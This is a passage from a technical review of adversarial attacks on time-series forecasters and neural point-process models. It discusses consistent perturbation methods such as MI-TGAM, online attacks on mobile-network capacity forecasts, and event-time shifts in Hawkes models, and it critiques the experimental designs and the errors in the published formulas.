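The middle reading, 12, becomes 13 in one window and 11 in the next. A sensor reports only one number, so an attacker can't inject both. With one value per reading, the best way to raise all the forecasts is to raise every reading by 1, which raises each forecast by $2 - 1 = 1$ instead of 3.

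How much this consistency restriction weakens the attack depends on the attacker's goal. It does not weaken an attack meant to cause large errors in either direction, because the attacker can raise and lower alternate readings, which moves the forecasts by $+3$ and $-3$ in turn.

With the usual window length of 96, a thousand successive windows contain 96,000 input values but only 1,095 different readings. An attack that perturbs each window separately therefore sets about 88 times as many values as an attacker could change in the series itself.

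### One perturbation per timestamp

Su and colleagues move the perturbation from the window to the series. They call the result a temporally unified adversarial perturbation. Let $p_t$ be the change to the reading at time $t$, and $\delta_{n,l}$ the change to the $l$-th value of window $n$. The constraint is

$$\delta_{n,l} = p_{n+l-1},\qquad |p_t|\le\varepsilon\,|v_t|.$$

The first part changes a reading the same way in every window that contains it. The second is a proportional budget, applied to each variable separately.

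To choose $p_t$, the attacker adds up the gradients from all the windows that contain $v_t$. With $\mathcal T_t$ for that set of windows and $x_n^k$ for window $n$ after $k$ iterations, the steps are

$$g_t^k = \sum_{n\in\mathcal T_t}\nabla_{v_t} L\big(f(x_n^k),\,y_n\big),\qquad \omega_t^{k+1} = \mu\,\omega_t^k + \frac{g_t^k}{\|g_t^k\|_1},$$

$$p_t^{k+1} = \mathrm{clip}_{\varepsilon|v_t|}\big(p_t^k + \alpha\,|v_t|\,\mathrm{sign}(\omega_t^{k+1})\big).$$

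In the straight-line example, the forecast's derivative with respect to the middle reading is 2 in one window and $-1$ in the next. The sum is positive, so the attack raises the reading. The rest of the update is the momentum step of MI-FGSM, and Su and colleagues call the full method MI-TGAM. One backward pass through a window gives the derivatives for all 96 of its readings, so an iteration takes about as much computation as an iteration of PGD.

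Two details in the published update rule are worth checking before implementing it. First, the rule multiplies the step by $v_t$ where the formula above has $|v_t|$, so a negative reading reverses the step and lowers the loss. Negative values are common after standardisation, which sets the average to zero. Second, the momentum sum lags one step behind, as in Su and colleagues' version of MI-FGSM, so the first iteration would do nothing. Yet they report that a single iteration was nearly as strong as ten, so their code probably uses the up-to-date sum.

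### What the consistent attack achieved

Su and colleagues used three public datasets: ETT (measurements from electricity transformers), Electricity (customers' consumption) and Traffic (road occupancy). They trained four forecasters on the first 70% of each and attacked them on the last 20%. The forecasters were FreTS (simple fully connected layers), SegRNN (recurrent), TimesNet (convolutional) and iTransformer (a transformer). The attacks could change each value by at most 10%, and the iterated attacks took 10 steps of 1%.

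The table shows how much each attack raised the mean squared error, averaged over the four models. In the transfer rows, each model served in turn as the surrogate for attacks on the other three.

| Dataset and setting | FGSM | Iterated FGSM | PGD | MI-FGSM | MI-TGAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ETT, white-box | 6.1% | 6.3% | 4.6% | 6.4% | 10.9% |
| ETT, transfer | 4.3% | 4.2% | 3.1% | 4.3% | 6.5% |
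| Electricity, white-box | 8.0% | 7.5% | 5.4% | 8.4% | 25.7% |
| Electricity, transfer | 4.4% | 3.7% | 2.7% | 4.1% | 8.0% |
| Traffic, white-box | 3.1% | 3.1% | 1.9% | 3.1% | 9.5% |
| Traffic, transfer | 0.6% | 0.6% | 0.1% | 0.6% | 2.1% |

iTransformer accounts for much of the 25.7% on Electricity. MI-TGAM raised its error by 55.6%, and the other three models' errors by 14.8% to 24.2%. The budget may partly explain why most of the other increases are small. The clean errors, between 0.15 and 0.69, indicate standardised data. If the 10% limit also applied to standardised values, the attacker could hardly change a reading near the average.

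Momentum roughly doubled the transfer rate in the image experiments by Dong's group, but it made little difference here. MI-FGSM raised the transferred error by at most 0.4 percentage points more than iterated FGSM did. The advantage of MI-TGAM therefore seems to come from summing over windows. Su and colleagues compare this with image attacks that average gradients over several transformed copies of a picture, so that the perturbation depends less on the details of one model. Neighbouring windows already provide such copies. In Su and colleagues' plots, MI-TGAM's perturbations looked much the same across the four models used to produce them, while MI-FGSM's differed widely.

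The choice of surrogate also mattered. On ETT and Electricity, MI-TGAM examples made on FreTS or SegRNN raised the other models' errors by 8.1% to 11.4%, compared with 4.0% to 5.6% for examples made on TimesNet or iTransformer. On Electricity, iTransformer was both the easiest model to attack directly and the worst surrogate. On Traffic, every transferred attack, including MI-TGAM, lowered SegRNN's error.

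Su and colleagues also varied the settings on ETT with SegRNN. MI-TGAM's lead grew as they raised the budget from 5% to 20%. Lengthening the input from 48 to 120 readings lowered the error under every attack, and they suggest that the extra context made the forecasts more stable. However, they plot the error after the attack, which would also fall if the longer input simply improved the clean forecast, so this result may not contradict the rule of thumb that more inputs give an attacker more leverage.

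### Were the other attacks at a disadvantage?

The eight competing attacks still computed a separate perturbation for every window. To make the perturbations consistent, Su and colleagues randomly picked one of the conflicting values for each reading. In the straight-line example, the middle reading then changes by $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability, and the average effect on the forecasts is zero. If 60 of a reading's 96 windows give $+\varepsilon$ and the other 36 give $-\varepsilon$, a random pick changes the reading by $0.25\varepsilon$ on average, while summing the gradients would usually give the full $+\varepsilon$.

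Su and colleagues ran one comparison without the constraint, using TimesNet on the Traffic dataset. It shows how much random picking matters. The table gives the rise in squared error. The direction-choosing attack is Jiao and colleagues' method, which pushes each forecast up or down.

| White-box attack | Separate values in each window | One value per reading |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 85.9% | 3.8% |
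| PGD | 59.6% | 2.8% |
| Direction-choosing attack | 105.3% | 1.2% |
| MI-TGAM | | 15.5% |

Su and colleagues attribute the gap between MI-TGAM and the unconstrained attacks to the consistency constraint. But this comparison doesn't resolve the objection about random picking. FGSM kept less than a twentieth of its effect, and the strongest unconstrained attack became the weakest of the gradient attacks. These drops reflect both the constraint itself and a poor way of meeting it.

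A better baseline would give each reading the sign that most of its windows agree on, or keep the value chosen when the reading first appeared. The majority vote would probably close much of the gap, since it is close to a single MI-TGAM iteration, which weights the windows by gradient size instead of equally. The experiments show that one consistent perturbation can harm forecasts along a whole series, but much of MI-TGAM's large lead over the image attacks comes from how the experiment handled those attacks' conflicting values for the same reading.

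The unconstrained transfer results are fairer to the baselines. Examples made on TimesNet raised the other models' errors by an average of 0.87% with MI-TGAM and 0.17% with FGSM, even though MI-TGAM had to respect the constraint and FGSM did not. But the difference is less than one percentage point and comes from one dataset and one surrogate.

### Why PGD came out weaker than FGSM

In all six rows of the first results table, PGD did worse than single-step FGSM, even though PGD is supposed to be the stronger attack. Su and colleagues don't explain this, but a short calculation does. They set the step size to $\varepsilon/K$, so $K$ steps can move a value by at most $\varepsilon$ in total. FGSM and iterated FGSM start with zero perturbation, so they end exactly at the edge of the budget if the gradient keeps its sign.

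PGD starts at a random point $u$, uniform between $-\varepsilon$ and $\varepsilon$. Suppose the gradient stays positive. From a start above zero, the steps reach $\varepsilon$ and clipping keeps the value there. From a start below zero, they end at $u + \varepsilon$, which lies between 0 and $\varepsilon$ and averages $\varepsilon/2$. Each case has probability one half, so the average final perturbation is

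$$\tfrac12\cdot\varepsilon + \tfrac12\cdot\tfrac{\varepsilon}{2} = 0.75\,\varepsilon.$$

To first order, PGD should then raise the error about 75% as much as FGSM does. The ratios of the white-box averages are 0.75 on ETT, 0.68 on Electricity and 0.61 on Traffic.

The results for individual models fit better than the last two averages suggest. On Traffic, each of the four models had the same error under FGSM, iterated FGSM and MI-FGSM, as expected if no gradient changed sign. The PGD-to-FGSM ratios there are 0.75 for FreTS, 0.74 for TimesNet and 0.76 for iTransformer. Only SegRNN pulls the average down, because PGD slightly lowered its error. On Electricity, iterated FGSM raised iTransformer's error by 5.8% and FGSM by 8.7%, so some gradients must have changed sign, and the calculation doesn't apply.

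The ratio should also fall when the attack has a large effect, because part of the squared error grows with the square of the shift in the forecast, and $0.75^2$ is only 0.56. In the unconstrained test, where the errors rose most, the ratio was 0.69.

Larger steps fix this problem. If the steps can cover a total distance of $s\varepsilon$, with $s$ between 0 and 2, the average final perturbation is $\varepsilon\,(1-(2-s)^2/4)$. It reaches $\varepsilon$ only at $s = 2$, because a start at $-\varepsilon$ has to cross the whole range. With ten steps, each step must therefore be at least $0.2\varepsilon$, twice what Su and colleagues used. An image study, *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026), uses $0.25\varepsilon$ and describes this as consistent with common practice.

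*How many dimensions are required to find an adversarial example?* (2023) reports the same problem for images, where PGD's effective budget was well below $\varepsilon$ with some standard step sizes. For L2 budgets, it proposes a step size of $\varepsilon/\sqrt K$ for $K$ steps, or about $0.32\varepsilon$ for ten steps.

### Readings that do not exist yet

Even a consistent perturbation may be impossible to inject into a live feed. To choose $p_t$, MI-TGAM sums over all the windows that contain $v_t$. The last of these windows starts at time $t$, with inputs running to $t+95$ and targets to $t+191$. With hourly readings, the attacker would need almost eight days of future data before changing the current value. Replacing the true targets in the loss with the model's clean forecasts solves only part of the problem, because most of the windows also contain inputs that do not exist yet.

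The method therefore suits a worst-case test on recorded data, or an attacker who can edit a stored series before the forecaster reads it. An attacker on a live feed has to choose each change as the data arrive, which researchers call an online attack. *Real-Time Adversarial Attacks* (Gong, Li and colleagues, 2019) describes a trade-off between seeing and acting. As the series arrives, the attacker sees more of the readings but has fewer left to change, whereas FGSM assumes the attacker can see every reading and still change all of them.

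An attacker can run an ordinary offline attack on many complete recordings, then train a recurrent network on the results to predict the perturbation for a later point from the readings so far. The network then runs on live data without further optimisation. This method has been demonstrated on a speech-command recogniser, which makes a single decision at the end of a recording.

Forecasters keep making predictions, so each change has several consequences to weigh. Chen and Zhu (2019), in *Optimal Attack against Autoregressive Models by Manipulating the Environment*, treat the attack as a control problem, like steering a vehicle. At each time the attacker applies a push $u_t$ to the quantity being forecast. The push becomes part of the history that all later forecasts use, so the perturbation is consistent automatically. For an attacker who cares about every forecast of the next value, the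 aim is to minimise

$$\mathbb E\Big[\sum_t\big(\hat y_{t+1\mid t}-y^{\dagger}_{t+1\mid t}\big)^2+\lambda\sum_t u_t^2\Big],$$

where $\hat y_{t+1\mid t}$ is the forecast made at time $t$, $y^\dagger_{t+1\mid t}$ is the value the attacker wants it to have and $\lambda$ sets the cost of pushing.

If the forecaster and the underlying process are both linear, control theory gives a formula for the best push based on the most recent readings. Otherwise, the attacker plans several steps ahead, assuming zero noise. The attacker then carries out only the first push and plans again when the next reading arrives. The attacker has to know how the process evolves or estimate it from data. The pushes change the real quantity, so their effects can last longer than those of a false sensor reading.

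Joe, Shin and Hamm (2022), in *Online Evasion Attacks on Recurrent Models*, use a similar plan-and-repeat scheme with PGD. A second network predicts the coming inputs, and PGD optimises the current perturbation together with those for the predicted inputs. The attacker applies only the current perturbation. They compare this predictive attack with a greedy attack, which considers only the current output, and a clairvoyant attack, which sees the true future.

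On four classification datasets, the predictive attack produced the target labels 98% as often as the clairvoyant attack and 138% as often as the greedy one. Planning further ahead helped only until the predictions became unreliable. A cruder version that used randomly drawn past inputs instead of predictions still achieved 93% of the predictive attack's performance. Most of the benefit therefore came from accounting for how a change to the current input persists in the network's memory, and good predictions added little.

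### An online attack on mobile-network forecasts

An attacker who wants forecasts to be wrong, without a chosen target, depends more on predicting future readings. Miermont, Fiandrino and Suarez-Tangil (2026) measured this dependence in *On the Effects of Online Black-Box Attacks against Mobile Network Capacity Forecasters*. In their attack, input windows share readings, and the attacker cannot change past readings and does not know future ones. The attacked model is a convolutional network that reads the last six traffic measurements of a mobile-network cell and predicts the capacity the operator should reserve for the next interval.

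The attacker monitors traffic through unencrypted control channels and changes it with devices connected to the network. The attacker raises the load by making these devices send extra traffic and lowers it by disconnecting devices that would normally be transmitting. The attacker can perturb only the current measurement but does so at every interval, so after six intervals every value in the window is perturbed.

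The attack has only one value to choose, so it needs no gradient. It queries the model with the measurement unchanged, raised by $\varepsilon$, and lowered by $\varepsilon$, then keeps the option with the highest loss. The loss compares the forecast with the attacker's own estimate of future traffic.

Trying both directions matters here because the loss is lopsided. On a scale where 1 is peak traffic, the loss is about 1 when the reserved capacity falls short of demand, falls to 0 as the excess capacity reaches 0.1, and then rises slowly. Suppose the model reserves 0.15 more than needed, for a loss of 0.05, and the attacker can shift the forecast by 0.1. The gradient points upwards, so a sign step would raise the forecast and increase the loss to only 0.15. Lowering the forecast instead increases the loss to 0.5.

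Miermont and colleagues tested 25 cells in Milan, measured every 10 minutes, and 30 cells from an International Telecommunication Union (ITU) dataset, measured hourly. They simulated the attacker's estimates by adding noise to the true future traffic. The better estimates had a mean squared error of 0.025, or a typical error of about 0.16.

| Dataset, with a budget of 10% of peak traffic | Loss before the attack | Loss after the attack | Intervals with too little capacity, before and after |
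|---|---|---|---|
| Milan | 0.13 | 0.31 | 2.9% and 10.5% |
| ITU | 0.13 | 0.23 | 2.3% and 4.4% |

An attacker with perfect knowledge of the future raised the loss in Milan to about 3.1 times its normal level, compared with 2.4 times for one using the better estimates. The estimates thus gave about two thirds of the increase that perfect knowledge did. The shortfall is much larger than the 2% that Joe and colleagues found, probably because the goals differ. Their attacker aims for fixed target labels and needs the future only as input to the model. In the capacity attack, the future also determines which forecasts count as wrong, so a bad estimate can shift the input in the wrong direction.

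The attack shifted the forecasts by similar amounts in both datasets, 20.8% in Milan and 17.2% in the ITU data. It did more damage in Milan because more of the clean forecasts there were only just above demand, so lowering them slightly left the cell short of capacity. The same model design can look more or less robust depending on how much margin its forecasts normally leave.

After the attacker stopped, the damage was greatest in the first forecast, still noticeable in the second, and then faded as the altered measurements left the window. Models retrained on the attacked data did worse on clean data, but somewhat surprisingly, random changes did more harm than changes of the same size that the attacker chose. At a budget of 20% of peak traffic, random changes raised the later loss by 0.25, while changes based on the better estimates raised it by 0.02.

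The simulated estimates make the attacker somewhat too strong because their errors average zero. A real forecaster might miss the same sudden surge as the model under attack and then choose the wrong direction when it matters. Miermont and colleagues therefore treat their results as an upper limit on the attack's strength for estimates of that accuracy. They also optimised each change for the next forecast alone, so a longer horizon could make the attack stronger or weaker.

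### Attacking only some of the forecasts

An attacker may also want to act rarely, to save effort or avoid notice. *INTARG*, published in April 2026, proposes a rule for choosing when to attack. It targets a convolutional network that predicts electricity use one step ahead. For each forecast, a second model gives a prediction interval, a range that should contain the true value with a set probability. The attack changes the input only when the current interval is among the widest 10% of recent intervals, using FGSM, iterated FGSM or a momentum attack.

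The rule selects the steps where the forecaster is least certain, many of them during peak demand, because a wide interval normally indicates low confidence. The paper describes these steps as the ones where the model is most confident, even though it also says that the intervals widen in volatile periods.

The main result in *INTARG* is an error up to 2.42 times that of an attack that acts about as often but ignores the interval widths, with fewer than 10% of the steps attacked. Each error is the root mean squared error over the attacked steps only. The ratio does not measure an increase over the clean error, which *INTARG* does not give for the selected steps. Those steps were probably harder to predict even without an attack, so part of the difference would exist anyway.

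The effect of the budget suggests that this part is large. On data from one household, the errors under FGSM were:

| Budget | Attack on steps with wide intervals | Attack that ignores interval width | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.253 | 0.117 | 2.16 |
| 0.10 | 0.288 | 0.174 | 1.66 |
| 0.15 | 0.297 | 0.237 | 1.25 |

Tripling the budget doubled the error of the attack that ignores interval width but raised the selective attack's error by only 17%. If the perturbations had caused most of the selective attack's error, that error should have grown much faster. With iterated FGSM and the largest budget, the ratio fell to 1.08.

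The selective attack also brings back the problem of overlapping windows. Since unselected inputs stay clean, a reading altered for one forecast can apparently return to its true value for the next. On a real feed, the altered reading would remain in later windows and affect those forecasts too, including ones the attacker meant to leave alone.

A fairer test of the selection rule would keep each altered reading in the series and report the error on the selected steps without an attack, with random changes of the same size, and with the gradient attack. Miermont and colleagues included the random condition and found that the chosen perturbations consistently damaged the forecasts more than random ones did.

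## Shifting event times in point-process models

An attack on a forecaster changes the values of readings but not their timestamps. An event without a mark has no value to change, so an attacker has to move it in time, delete it or add another event. Moving events is the most similar to changing pixels, because times are real numbers and a point-process model's likelihood is usually differentiable with respect to them.

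### How one shift lowers a likelihood

Take a Hawkes process with background rate $\mu = 0.2$, in which each event adds a boost of $\alpha = 0.8$ that decays at rate $\beta = 1$:

$$\lambda(t) = \mu + \sum_{t_i<t}\alpha\,e^{-\beta(t-t_i)}.$$

Omi, Ueda and Aihara (2019), in *Fully Neural Network based Model for General Temporal Point Processes*, use this process as a test case. They write the log-likelihood of the next event, given the events so far, as

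$$\log p(t_{i+1}\mid t_1,\dots,t_i) = \log\lambda(t_{i+1}) - \int_{t_i}^{t_{i+1}}\lambda(t)\,dt.$$

Suppose one event occurs at time 0 and the next at time 1, and the attacker reports the first event 0.1 too early:

| | First event at 0 | First event at −0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Intensity at time 1 | 0.494 | 0.466 |
| Log of that intensity | −0.705 | −0.763 |
| Integral of the intensity since the first event | 0.706 | 0.754 |
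| Log-likelihood of the second event | −1.410 | −1.517 |

The shift lowers the likelihood because the boost from the first event has had longer to fade by time 1 and because the period without events is longer.

FGSM would find this shift. If $\phi(\tau)$ is the intensity at time $\tau$ after the first event, the derivative of the log-likelihood with respect to the gap is $\phi'(\tau)/\phi(\tau)-\phi(\tau)$, which is −1.09 at $\tau = 1$. A step of 0.1 should lower the log-likelihood by 0.109, and the actual drop is 0.106. The loss is so close to linear at this budget that taking more steps would make the attack almost no stronger.

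Moving an event in the middle of a sequence earlier shortens the gap before it and lengthens the gap after it. If the loss covers every event and the model conditions only on the most recent one, the derivative with respect to the event's time is the difference between the derivatives with respect to the two gaps. This difference is zero when events are evenly spaced. An attack that perturbs the gaps directly would still have a nonzero gradient.

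### Event times or the gaps between them

An attacker shifts each event time $t_i$ by $\delta_i$, with $|\delta_i|\le\varepsilon$. The gap between neighbours changes by $\delta_i-\delta_{i-1}$, which ranges from $-2\varepsilon$ to $2\varepsilon$, so two events less than $2\varepsilon$ apart may swap places. As *Advances in Temporal Point Processes* (2025) explains, independent gaps with an exponential distribution produce a Poisson process with a constant rate. At a rate of 1 and with $\varepsilon = 0.1$, about 18% of gaps ($1-e^{-0.2}$) are short enough for a swap. The Hawkes process above also averages one event per unit of time, but its events come in bursts, and in the long run about 42% of its gaps are below 0.2.

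Swaps can defeat the attack even when the events have no marks. Suppose two events occur at 1.00 and 1.05, and the gradient points towards a shorter gap. FGSM moves the earlier event to 1.10 and the later one to 0.95. Once the events are back in order, the gap is 0.15, three times as long as before, when the step was meant to shorten it. If the code doesn't sort the events, the network receives a gap of −0.15, which no real sequence contains.

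A simple way to preserve the order of events is to limit each shift to less than half the distance to the nearest neighbour, but then the events in a burst can barely move. Chakraborty and colleagues use a less restrictive constraint, $t_i+\delta_i < t_{i+1}+\delta_{i+1}$, which lets a whole burst move together.

Perturbing the gaps instead keeps the events in order as long as every gap stays positive. This still requires a lower limit, since shortening every gap by 0.1 would make about 10% of the gaps in the Poisson process and 26% of those in the Hawkes process negative. More importantly, changes to the gaps accumulate, because an event's time is the sum of all the gaps before it. If an attacker lengthens 20 gaps by 0.1 each, the last event comes 2 units late. If each event time can shift by at most 0.1, the 20 gaps together can grow by at most 0.2.

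Such a drift is likely in a Hawkes process, because lengthening any earlier gap moves older events further into the past and lowers the current intensity. The derivatives for all the past gaps therefore have the same sign, so FGSM will either lengthen or shorten all of them.

The effect of perturbing gaps rather than event times depends on how long past events influence the model. For a long run of events one unit apart, the Hawkes intensity just after the latest event is 1.466. Lengthening every gap by 0.1 lowers it to 1.399. Moving the latest event 0.1 later and all the others 0.1 earlier lowers it to 1.381. Although the gap attack causes more drift, the time attack has a slightly larger effect because it widens the most recent gap by 0.2 and the influence of older events fades quickly in this process.

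By contrast, the gap attack is stronger against a model that estimates a slowly changing rate from its last 20 gaps. At 2 events per unit, those gaps span 10 units. A gap attack can stretch them to 12, which lowers the estimated rate to 1.67, while a time attack can stretch them only to 10.2, which lowers it to 1.96. A result for $\varepsilon = 0.1$ is therefore hard to interpret without knowing whether the budget limits changes to gaps or to event times.

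An attacker can also perturb the logarithm of each gap, which Omi and colleagues mention as an alternative network input. A budget of 0.1 then allows a gap of 1 to vary between about 0.90 and 1.11, and a gap of 0.01 to vary by about 0.001. This keeps gaps positive and preserves bursts, but the shifts still accumulate along the sequence.

### Eight attacks on two neural models

In 2022, Khorshidi and colleagues published what were, to their knowledge, the first adversarial attacks on neural point processes. They attacked two recurrent models that take the gaps between events as input. In the exponential hazard model, the intensity follows an exponential curve between events. In the fully neural model from Omi's group, a second network outputs the integral of the intensity, and positive weights on the connections from the elapsed time ensure that this integral never decreases.

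They simulated 100,000 events from each of three processes: the Hawkes process above; a self-correcting process with intensity $\exp(t-N)$, where $N$ is the number of earlier events; and a Poisson process whose rate, $0.99\sin(2\pi t/20000)+1$, varies slowly between 0.01 and 1.99. They also used crime reports from Chicago.

The budget was $\varepsilon = 0.1$ throughout, and the iterated attacks took 10 steps of 0.01. All three simulated processes average about one event per unit of time, so the budget is roughly a tenth of the average gap. In the Poisson process, though, the budget is a fifth of the typical gap at the peak rate and a thousandth at the lowest rate.

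Four of the attacks are versions of FGSM, iterated FGSM, PGD and MI-FGSM that follow the gradient of the training loss. Two more also shift existing events:

- Random-start FGSM adds a random perturbation of size $\alpha$ and then takes one gradient step of size $\varepsilon-\alpha$. It is a cheap, single-step relative of PGD.
- The saliency attack changes only two entries in the sequence, those where the derivative of the loss is largest and smallest.

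The remaining two attacks delete the first event in the sequence and insert another at a random point between the first and last event times. The gradient-guided version then moves the inserted event along the gradient. The random version leaves it in place and needs no access to the model, so Khorshidi and colleagues treat it as a black-box attack.

They motivate the random version with the example of a false crime report to the police. Such a report would not erase a real crime from the record, but deleting the first event makes sense for a network with a fixed input length. Omi's group gives its networks only the last 5, 10, 20 or 40 events, so the oldest event drops out of the input when a new one is added.

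Replacing an event can have a much larger effect than shifting one. In the two-event example, a false event at 0.9 raises the intensity at time 1 from 0.494 to 1.218. This is about 26 times the change caused by moving the first event by 0.1. The two kinds of attack don't share a budget, so ranking them together gives little evidence of which method searches better.

### Checking the published formulas

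The clipping rule for all three iterated attacks has an error. As published, each step is

$$x^{k+1} = x^k+\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\cdot),\qquad x^{k+1}\leftarrow\mathrm{clip}\big(x^{k+1},\;x^{k+1}-\varepsilon,\;x^{k+1}+\varepsilon\big).$$

The clipping limits are centred on the value being clipped, when they should be centred on the clean input $x$. The value therefore always lies between them, and the clipping does nothing. This makes no difference for iterated FGSM and MI-FGSM at the published settings, because 10 steps of $\varepsilon/10$ can't add up to more than $\varepsilon$. With more steps or larger ones, the perturbation could exceed $\varepsilon$.

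PGD can exceed the stated budget of $\varepsilon = 0.1$ even at the published settings, because it starts with a random perturbation of up to $\varepsilon$ and can then move by another $\varepsilon$. The largest possible change is therefore 0.2.

The random start is also flawed. It draws an offset for each value from a normal distribution with standard deviation 1 and clips it to $\pm 0.1$. About 92% of the draws fall outside that range, so nearly every value starts exactly $\varepsilon$ above or below its clean value. If the gradient keeps its sign, a starting offset of $\varepsilon$ in the direction of the attack's steps grows to $2\varepsilon$, and one in the opposite direction shrinks to zero. The average shift is $\varepsilon$, as with FGSM, but nearly half of the values hardly change and nearly half exceed the limit.

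Correcting only the clipping would reduce PGD's average shift to about $0.52\varepsilon$. A tester who corrects the clipping also needs a uniform random start and, as with forecasters, ten steps of at least $0.2\varepsilon$ each.

The saliency attack appears to have a sign error. With $g_i$ for the largest derivative and $g_j$ for the smallest, the published changes are

$$\delta_i = +\varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(g_i),\qquad \delta_j = -\varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(g_j).$$

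To first order, the loss changes by $\varepsilon(|g_i|-|g_j|)$, so the change at $j$ counteracts the change at $i$. If "smallest" means the most negative derivative, the two effects could nearly cancel. If it means the derivative closest to zero, the change at $j$ barely affects the loss. With a plus sign in both places, the loss would rise by $\varepsilon(|g_i|+|g_j|)$.

The loop in the gradient-guided replacement runs while the gradient is still changing and $\alpha<\varepsilon$. Nothing in the loop changes $\alpha$ or $\varepsilon$, so the second condition never stops it. The inserted event moves by $\alpha$ times the raw gradient, with no limit on the total distance.

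The published Hawkes intensity also lacks the minus sign in its exponent, so the effect of each event would grow without bound over time. This is surely a misprint, since Omi et al. give the same process with the minus sign. The code may also be free of the other errors, but anyone who implements the attacks from the published formulas will reproduce them.

### Whether the attacks moved times or gaps

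Khorshidi and colleagues do not state whether the entries of the input sequence $X$ are event times or gaps. Their wording suggests times, because they write about inserting an "event time" between the first and last events and describe the altered sequences as close to the originals "in time space".

The formulas fit gaps between events better than event times. Both networks take gaps as input, so the input gradient is taken with respect to gaps. The single-step FGSM rule clips to the smallest and largest values in $X$. If $X$ contains gaps, this keeps every gap positive and the events in order. Clipping event times would only keep events between the first and last times, and they could still change order.

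The replacement algorithm also suggests that $X$ contains gaps between events rather than event times. It draws a random value between the minimum and maximum of $X$ and inserts it at a separately chosen random position. The result is a valid sequence if the values are gaps, but if they were times, this would usually put an event out of order, and the algorithm has no sorting step.

The attacks therefore more likely perturb gaps, but this is not certain. The difference affects what the results mean, because a perturbation of 0.1 per gap could move the last of 20 events by 2 units. The iterated attacks also have no equivalent of the clip to the smallest and largest values. If they act on gaps, they can make any gap shorter than 0.1 negative, which includes about a quarter of the gaps in the Hawkes data.

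Overlapping inputs could also cause the same conflicts as for forecasters. A network that uses the last 20 gaps receives each gap in 20 successive inputs, and the published attacks alter each input separately.

### Which attacks worked, and by which measure

At $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the attacks changed the models' performance by a statistically significant amount, although Khorshidi and colleagues note that a strong effect needs a larger budget. Iterated FGSM was the most effective white-box attack overall. It raised the negative log-likelihood of both the exponential hazard model and the fully neural model, but harmed the exponential hazard model less.

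Iterated FGSM beat PGD, which is surprising because the published PGD could move values twice as far. The faulty random start may explain this, since PGD uses its ten steps to move about half of the values back to where they began. Khorshidi and colleagues suggest that their PGD can serve as a "universal first-order attack", a term from the work of Mądry's group on images, but this is hard to reconcile with their own ranking.

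They also conclude that the mean absolute error is the least expressive measure of an attack. The other measures they used were the mean negative log-likelihood, the "fooling error" and a relative increase in error. The fooling error is the average distance between a model's predictions for the altered and the clean input. The relative measure is the average of

$$2\cdot\frac{e'-e}{e'+e},$$

where $e$ is the error on the clean input and $e'$ the error on the altered one. The average includes only the inputs for which this quantity is positive, which means only those for which the attack made the prediction worse.

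Both measures can be large even when the predictions are no worse on average. Suppose every clean prediction has an error of 1, and the attack moves each prediction by 0.1, raising half of the errors to 1.1 and lowering the other half to 0.9. The mean absolute error is still 1, but the fooling error is 0.1 and the relative measure shows an increase of 9.5%, results that random noise could also produce.

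The low sensitivity of the mean absolute error may therefore be a strength, if the attacks mostly moved point predictions without making them less accurate. Its main weakness is that it ignores the rest of the predicted distribution. Omi and colleagues use the median as the point prediction, computed as the elapsed time at which the integral of the intensity reaches $\log 2$. An attack that spreads out the distribution around the same median would raise the negative log-likelihood but leave the absolute error unchanged. A test should report both metrics, along with the effect of random shifts of the same size.

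### Transfer to another point-process model

For the transfer tests, Khorshidi and colleagues trained larger surrogates of the same design as the target. The surrogates had more recurrent units or, for the fully neural model, more layers or more units per layer in the network that outputs the integral. The researchers then fed the adversarial examples made on each surrogate to the target.

Single-step attacks transferred better than iterated ones. Iterated FGSM, the strongest white-box attack, was ineffective when transferred. Single-step attacks worked both directly and through a surrogate against the fully neural model, but needed direct access to the exponential hazard model. These tests cover only an easy case of transfer because the surrogates shared the target's design. An attacker who didn't know the design might do worse.

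Momentum did not improve transfer, although Dong's group used it for that purpose in their image experiments. This is probably because FGSM, iterated FGSM and MI-FGSM all produce the same perturbation when no gradient changes sign, as apparently happened in some of Su and colleagues' forecasting tests. The loss in the two-event example is nearly linear, which suggests that sign changes are rare at this budget.

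### Did the attacks make the process explosive?

Khorshidi and colleagues also fitted Hawkes processes to the altered events and to the events that the models predicted from them, to test whether an attack could mislead someone who estimates $\mu$, $\alpha$ and $\beta$ from the data. The key quantity is the branching ratio, the average number of further events that each event directly triggers. The process is subcritical if this ratio is below 1, so bursts die out, and supercritical if it is above 1, so the number of events grows without limit.

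Khorshidi, in *Adversarial Attacks and Defense Mechanisms to Improve Robustness*, a doctoral thesis that includes this work, concludes that the attacks turned a subcritical process into a supercritical one. The fitted values give little support for this. The 2022 paper defines the branching ratio as $\alpha/\beta$:

| Events used for the fit | Fully neural: α | β | α/β | Exponential: α | β | α/β |
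|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean test events | 0.874 | 0.911 | 0.96 | 0.874 | 0.911 | 0.96 |
| After first-order attacks | 1.00 | 1.30 | 0.77 | 1.00 | 1.30 | 0.77 |
| After gradient-guided replacement | 0.99 | 0.908 | 1.09 | 0.99 | 1.02 | 0.97 |
| After random replacement | 0.999 | 1.15 | 0.87 | 0.999 | 1.10 | 0.91 |
| Predictions, no attack | 0.879 | 0.843 | 1.04 | 0.870 | 0.943 | 0.92 |
| Predictions, FGSM | 0.883 | 0.783 | 1.13 | 0.871 | 0.924 | 0.94 |
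| Predictions, iterated FGSM | 0.884 | 0.777 | 1.14 | 0.871 | 0.916 | 0.95 |
| Predictions, gradient-guided replacement | 0.888 | 0.737 | 1.20 | 0.881 | 0.820 | 1.07 |
| Predictions, random replacement | 0.730 | 5.35 | 0.14 | 0.841 | 1.00 | 0.84 |

By this definition, the first-order attacks lowered the ratio of the event data from 0.96 to 0.77. Of the altered event sets, only the one made by gradient-guided replacement against the fully neural model has a ratio above 1. The ratio for that model's predictions is above 1 even without an attack.

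The thesis's case would be somewhat stronger under the definition used by Omi's group, which writes the boost as $\alpha\beta e^{-\beta s}$, where $s$ is the time since the event. This makes $\alpha$ itself the branching ratio, and the clean fits seem to use this form. The average rate of a Hawkes process is the background rate $\mu$ divided by 1 minus the branching ratio. The published background rate for the clean events is 0.0129. If that is a misprint for 0.129, the average rate is $0.129/(1-0.874)\approx1.02$, close to the simulated process's rate of 1, and the same correction works for the models' predictions. On this reading, the first-order attacks raised the branching ratio from 0.874 to 1.00, which is at the boundary but not past it.

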